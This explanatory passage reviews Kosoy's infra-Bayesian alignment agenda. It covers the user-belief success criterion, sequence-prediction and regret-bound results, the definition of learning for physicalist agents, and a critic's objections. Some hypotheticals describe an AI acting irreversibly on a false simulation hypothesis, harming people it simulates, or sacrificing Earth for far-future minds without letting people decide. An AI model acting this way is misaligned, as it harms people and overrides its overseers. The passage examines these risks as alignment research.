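In 2023 Kosoy also proposed a criterion for success, under which an AI is aligned if it maximizes the user's expected utility as judged by the user's own beliefs. Relying on those beliefs instead of more accurate ones doesn't stop the AI from learning.

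Suppose Alice thinks a medicine has a 50% chance of working. An AI that starts with the same belief and revises its estimate after reading a new clinical trial is doing what she would want when she decides whether to switch it on. An AI that starts out certain that the medicine works, and stays certain whatever the trial finds, fails the criterion even if it shares her goals. Kosoy calls agreement about goals axiological alignment, which depends on the agency measure, and agreement about beliefs epistemic alignment, which depends on the agreement conjecture.

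Both also depend on whether Alice is a physicalist agent. If she is, the AI can treat her as an agent of its own kind. If she isn't, either a physicalist AI has to translate her values into its own terms, or Kosoy can instead use a transcartesian agent, which scores Alice's experiences directly. Each of the transcartesian agent's hypotheses includes a map from the state of the world to the history of Alice's actions and observations, and those actions must match the outputs of her program.

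The drawback is that bridge rules return, this time for Alice's viewpoint. The AI may come to believe simulation hypotheses that a physicalist would dismiss. Kosoy argues that this is not a failure of alignment, since Alice would find those hypotheses equally convincing. That is correct by Kosoy's criterion, but Alice could still be harmed if such a hypothesis were false and the AI did something irreversible because of it.

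### What an implementation needs

Soto's summary of the 2022 version lists four things that must go right, besides his condition about moral development. The theory of agency must give common-sense answers in real, fuzzy cases. The AI must fit a very specific overall design without losing much capability. It must also have a good enough model of a human, or some other defence against simulators. The remaining technical work must produce something usable.

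The table turns the technical items into a checklist, with their state in October 2026.

| What is needed | State |
|---|---|
| A prior that is rich enough for the real world and that a computer can use | Open. Efficient methods exist for predicting highly repetitive sequences |
| Guarantees when no hypothesis describes the world fully | Proved for repeated decisions with a known reward, but without an efficient algorithm |
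| A definition of learning for physicalist agents | Proposed |
| An agency measure that works for real people | Candidate definitions, with no theorem that they recover a person's goals |
| A way to find the user and keep out simulators | Informal arguments and a conjecture |
| An AI whose actions follow from its hypotheses in the prescribed way | No design |

### A usable prior

No computer can calculate the simplicity prior exactly, so a usable prior has to leave out many hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that theorems in learning theory rule out an agent that treats every environment as possible. The problem is to choose a restricted set of hypotheses that still covers the regularities of the real world.

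*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which a program sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and has to guess the next. The paper gives algorithms that run fast, use little memory and make few mistakes whenever the sequence is simple by certain measures. Kosoy describes these measures as candidates for a tractable version of Kolmogorov complexity.

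One of them counts the rules needed to build the sequence by joining pieces together. For example, piece A could be "01", piece B could be A followed by A, piece C could be B followed by B, and so on. Twenty of these rules produce a sequence of 2<sup>20</sup> symbols, about a million. If m is the number of rules and n is the length, the algorithm makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes. Here m log n is 400, and the constant doesn't grow with the sequence. The bound for an older method by Feder and colleagues grows as n/√(log n), which is about 230,000 here, but it applies to a slightly different quantity, the extra errors compared with the best predictor that looks back a fixed number of steps.

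Another measure uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a symbol's position, written in some base, and returns the symbol. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, needs only two states in base 2, because a symbol is 1 if its position, counted from zero, has an odd number of ones in binary, and 0 otherwise. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two ones, so its symbol is 0.

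The algorithm for this second measure builds dictionaries of the blocks it has seen. In base 2, it stores pairs of symbols, then pairs of those pairs, and so on. To predict the next symbol, it looks for stored blocks that match the unfinished block at each level, moving up a level as long as any candidates remain. It then predicts the most common next symbol among the last remaining candidates.

This measure depends heavily on the base, and real sequences rarely have an obvious one. Counting rules instead avoids this problem. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers automata that read the position from the other end, which need different algorithms. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) covers a trade-off between efficiency and expressivity.

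Solomonoff's prior can find any pattern that a program can produce, while these methods look for repeated structure. A short program prints the digits of π, but nobody has found such repetition in them, so the bounds aren't useful for them. The algorithm also only observes a sequence without noise and takes no actions. The protocol needs a joint prior over physical worlds and the outputs of programs, in which an AI could find Alice. Still, the results show that an algorithm can combine speed, small memory and strong guarantees for some interesting sequences, which is a start on the first item in the checklist.

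### Guarantees when no hypothesis is complete

Standard guarantees for a learning agent depend on one of its hypotheses being true. An AI in Alice's office can't meet this condition, because a full description of the office would include the AI itself and people about as complicated as it is. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses hypotheses that describe only part of what happens and leave the rest unspecified.

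Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved how well an agent can learn with such hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns to every action a set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. The actual distribution can be any member of that set and can change each round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. The agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation. Its regret is how far its total reward falls short of the most it could have guaranteed if it had known a true hypothesis.

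Suppose the AI makes Alice's earlier choice between the 40-minute train and the bus. One true hypothesis puts the daily chance of a road closure between 10% and 50%, so the train again offers the best guarantee, 40 minutes. If the chance is really 10% every day and the AI always takes the train, it has no regret under this hypothesis, although the bus would average 26 minutes. Now suppose the AI also considers a narrower hypothesis, also true, that the chance is between 10% and 20%. Under this one, the bus guarantees an average of at most 32 minutes, so the AI has to learn to take the bus to have no regret. Better hypotheses therefore lead to better performance, even though none of them predicts the closures.

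Appel and Kosoy derive upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds differ, but they are close enough to determine which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow as the number of rounds raised to a power less than one. The algorithm behind the upper bound maintains an estimate of the world by imitating a prediction market. It chooses actions that either do well or help it distinguish between the hypotheses that still resemble the estimate.

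In one application, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is at most a constant times

H √(S<sup>3</sup>AT).

The earlier bound grew with T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the new one is better when T is large. After a million episodes, T<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. But if we also ignore constants, the new bound is no better than the worst possible result until T exceeds about S<sup>3</sup>A. Even with only 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is ten billion episodes. The algorithm is also too slow to use, and whether a fast one could match its dependence on T is an open question.

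The protocol is even further away. The AI has to infer Alice's utility, so that utility is not a known function of what the AI observes, and much of what she cares about happens out of its sight. The office can't return to its initial state after each mistake. The application also assumes that the agent knows the list of possible states. Kosoy's 2023 agenda mentions a bound for agents that don't know the list, but the bound grows with the number of possible ways to describe the world, and she expects that number to be astronomically large for a real agent.

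Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, examined a simpler question about incomplete hypotheses, with no actions or rewards. The learner sees a series of cases and names the set of outcomes it considers possible in each. For a parked car, the set should include staying still and pulling away, since the driver could do either, but not reaching 100 km/h within a second. The learner makes a mistake if the actual outcome is outside its set, or if its set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out.

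The number of unavoidable mistakes over N cases stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. Which of these happens depends on the hypotheses the learner considers. In ordinary online learning with definite predictions, only the first and last are possible.

Hypotheses that leave some outcomes open can make learning much harder. In one of Kosoy's examples, each of n hypotheses singles out a different one of n cases, requires the outcome there to be 1, and allows either 0 or 1 in all the others. When the learner sees a 1, it can't tell whether the outcome had to be 1 or just happened to be. With 1,000 such hypotheses, the learner makes 999 mistakes in the worst case, whereas it could always make fewer than ten if the 1,000 hypotheses made definite predictions. A prior with enormous numbers of incomplete hypotheses would therefore need additional structure for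 the learner to learn quickly. The theorem also requires a finite number of outcomes and a true hypothesis among those the learner considers.

### Learning for a physicalist agent

A trap is an action whose damage is permanent, so no learner can be sure of recovering from one. If one of two unmarked switches destroys the office, an AI can't safely find out which by trying them. Kosoy concludes that an agent can't in general learn the truth about the physical universe. But it can learn about mathematics if it has enough computing power and programs that are safe to run.

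Her proposed definition of learning for physicalist agents builds on this. It divides the AI into three modules:

1. The Simulator runs programs on request, including rough simulations of possible plans.
2. The Learner decides which programs to run, sees the results, and finally writes a program for the Controller.
3. The Controller runs that program and deals with the outside world.

The Learner receives no observations from outside during training. It succeeds if, as training gets longer, the expected loss of the finished system approaches the lowest that any policy could achieve under the true hypothesis about mathematics and a fixed prior about the physical world.

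Because the AI plans for the worst case, the Learner must choose its tests at random. If it tested programs in a predictable order, the worst case would be a world where the programs misbehave in exactly the ways its tests miss. But the worst case could also be a universe that runs many copies of the AI, where even a very unlucky series of tests will happen to one of them. The definition therefore allows a small difference between the AI's policy and one with low loss.

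The definition also ignores the side effects of the Simulator's work, including any harm to people it simulates, so that the Learner can experiment freely. Kosoy argues that a Learner with no access to outside observations is unlikely to discover how to attack other computers, and that engineers could let the finished system modify itself to become safer. The first argument is plausible for hacking but doesn't address harm to simulated people.

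This proposal weakens Kosoy's reply to Soto, which relied on the AI converging to the correct hypothesis. Under the new definition, the AI converges to the truth about mathematics and then plans with whatever prior about the physical world it was given. If that prior favours a simulation over Alice's office, more training won't correct it.

Removing the monotonicity principle still leaves a limit on what an agent can learn. Kosoy says an agent can learn that the universe runs a program, but can't confidently learn that it doesn't. For example, the AI may now be able to care that nobody is suffering in some distant simulation, but it can't count on ever learning that this is true.

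### Whether an ideal theory can help with real systems

A mathematician who spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism in Kosoy's mentorship programme published a largely critical review in early 2023. He accepted that people can sometimes use an ideal to predict real behaviour. For example, we can't read a chess champion's neurons, but we can predict that the champion won't fall for a four-move checkmate, because a perfect player wouldn't. But he doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal for this to work.

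He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. A better theory of rational choice wouldn't have helped the British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteacher make him peaceful. The reviewer expected advanced AI to be a similar patchwork of rules of thumb, only stranger. Kosoy guesses that real systems will still approximate the ideal well enough for the theory to be useful.

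The comparison is a stronger objection to using the theory to predict AI systems that other people build. Superimitation is a design, and an engineer who builds an AI to follow a theory has more reason to expect it to behave as the theory predicts. The reviewer replied that opaque training methods would probably produce a transformative AI before anyone had a design they understood.

The reviewer also complained that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but very few proofs that its agents do something AIXI can't. He thought this unsurprising, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them. Kosoy pointed to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, where a standard reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it, as long as the predictor's decision doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations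 that can't occur. The 2025 regret bounds further address the complaint, because they hold for worlds the agent can't fully describe. They don't address the reviewer's more serious objection that the theory has no solution for traps.

His main objection to physicalism was the monotonicity principle. Because of it, he called physicalism a failed framework and avoided studying the protocol closely. The conservative bridge transform, introduced two years later, answers that objection. He also worried about any AI that maximizes a fixed utility function. If such an AI discovered that random fluctuations will produce conscious brains long after the stars have burned out, it might sacrifice the Earth for those brains. He would want an AI to report the discovery and let people decide what to do.

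Kosoy hopes to handle such cases with a guarantee that covers discoveries nobody has thought of. Her criterion for success is a partial answer, because an AI that met it would react to the discovery as Alice's own values and beliefs recommend, given the same evidence. But nobody could check this in advance for a discovery nobody has imagined, and an error in Alice's inferred utility function might matter only in such a case.

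### The distance from deep learning

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting huge numbers of parameters. Kosoy acknowledges that they are extremely good at predicting the next word, but says the theory of why they generalize is still at an early stage. She leaves open whether an implementation of her protocol would resemble them, and says this depends mainly on what researchers learn about usable priors.

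One of her hopes is that a mathematical theory of deep learning would show how trained networks approximate an ideal agent. If so, the networks may already contain something like the prior that the protocol needs, and engineers could keep them as the part that learns. The reviewer was sceptical because he thought even a successful theory of the human brain would describe something very different from an ideal agent, and he expected the same of neural networks.

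Even if Kosoy is right about the prior, the protocol still needs hypotheses in which the AI can search for agents. A network that predicts what Alice will type next may contain a lot of information about her, but not in the form of a program with a boundary, a past and a causal link to the AI. Someone would have to extract that structure or train the network to produce it, and then make the AI's actions depend on the result.

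*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also speculates that AI systems, including language models, may eventually behave like physicalist agents. The argument is that physicalism was designed to solve one problem about how agents see their place in the world but also helped with several others, which suggests that it describes something fundamental. This is weak evidence about how trained networks will develop. A network that became a physicalist agent by itself would have no particular reason to look for Alice and adopt her values.

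An implementation might also be less capable than a competitor built without these constraints. Kosoy names three possible causes: the unusual goal, the adjustments to the prior that steer the AI away from traps, and the adjustments that guard against harmful side effects of computation. She says the total loss of capability might be small, or someone might prove that a large loss is unavoidable.

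### Whether the theory can arrive in time

In Kosoy's plan, researchers would first solve the main problems in the theory of agents. They would then turn the protocol from an informal model into a rigorous but unrealistic toy model, and gradually add limits on computing power. The next goal is a model that people could build at least in a utopian scenario, for example if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had a hundred years to get the AI running. Other sciences would supply facts the design needs, such as what a human is. Engineers would build the system only after these steps, using either formally verified code or a looser design with a convincing argument that its differences from the model don't matter.

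The protocol was at the informal stage in 2023, and the results of 2025 and 2026 belong to the first part of the plan. Kosoy ended her 2023 agenda by saying she hoped to see her readers in 2028 and warning that there might not be much time. In a review around the end of 2024, she said that the monotonicity principle had been by far the biggest problem with physicalism, and therefore with the protocol, and called the proposed solution potentially very important. She reported no toy model of superimitation. She also said that a shortage of competent researchers was still holding the work back, with more problems ready to work on than people to tackle them.

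AI systems that do research could relieve that shortage. One mathematician who reviewed the agenda asked what many automated alignment researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's open problems. Another reader thought that safety research on ideal agents such as AIXI deserved less priority than agendas built around automating research. These positions are compatible, because automated research needs precise questions and Kosoy's agenda supplies many. An AI could settle the agreement conjecture by finding a proof or a counterexample that people can check. But no proof can establish that the agency measure picks out what Alice wants, or that a mathematical "user" is the person at the keyboard. Someone has to judge whether those definitions match what they are supposed to describe, and to hand that judgment to an AI, people would already have to trust its understanding of human values.
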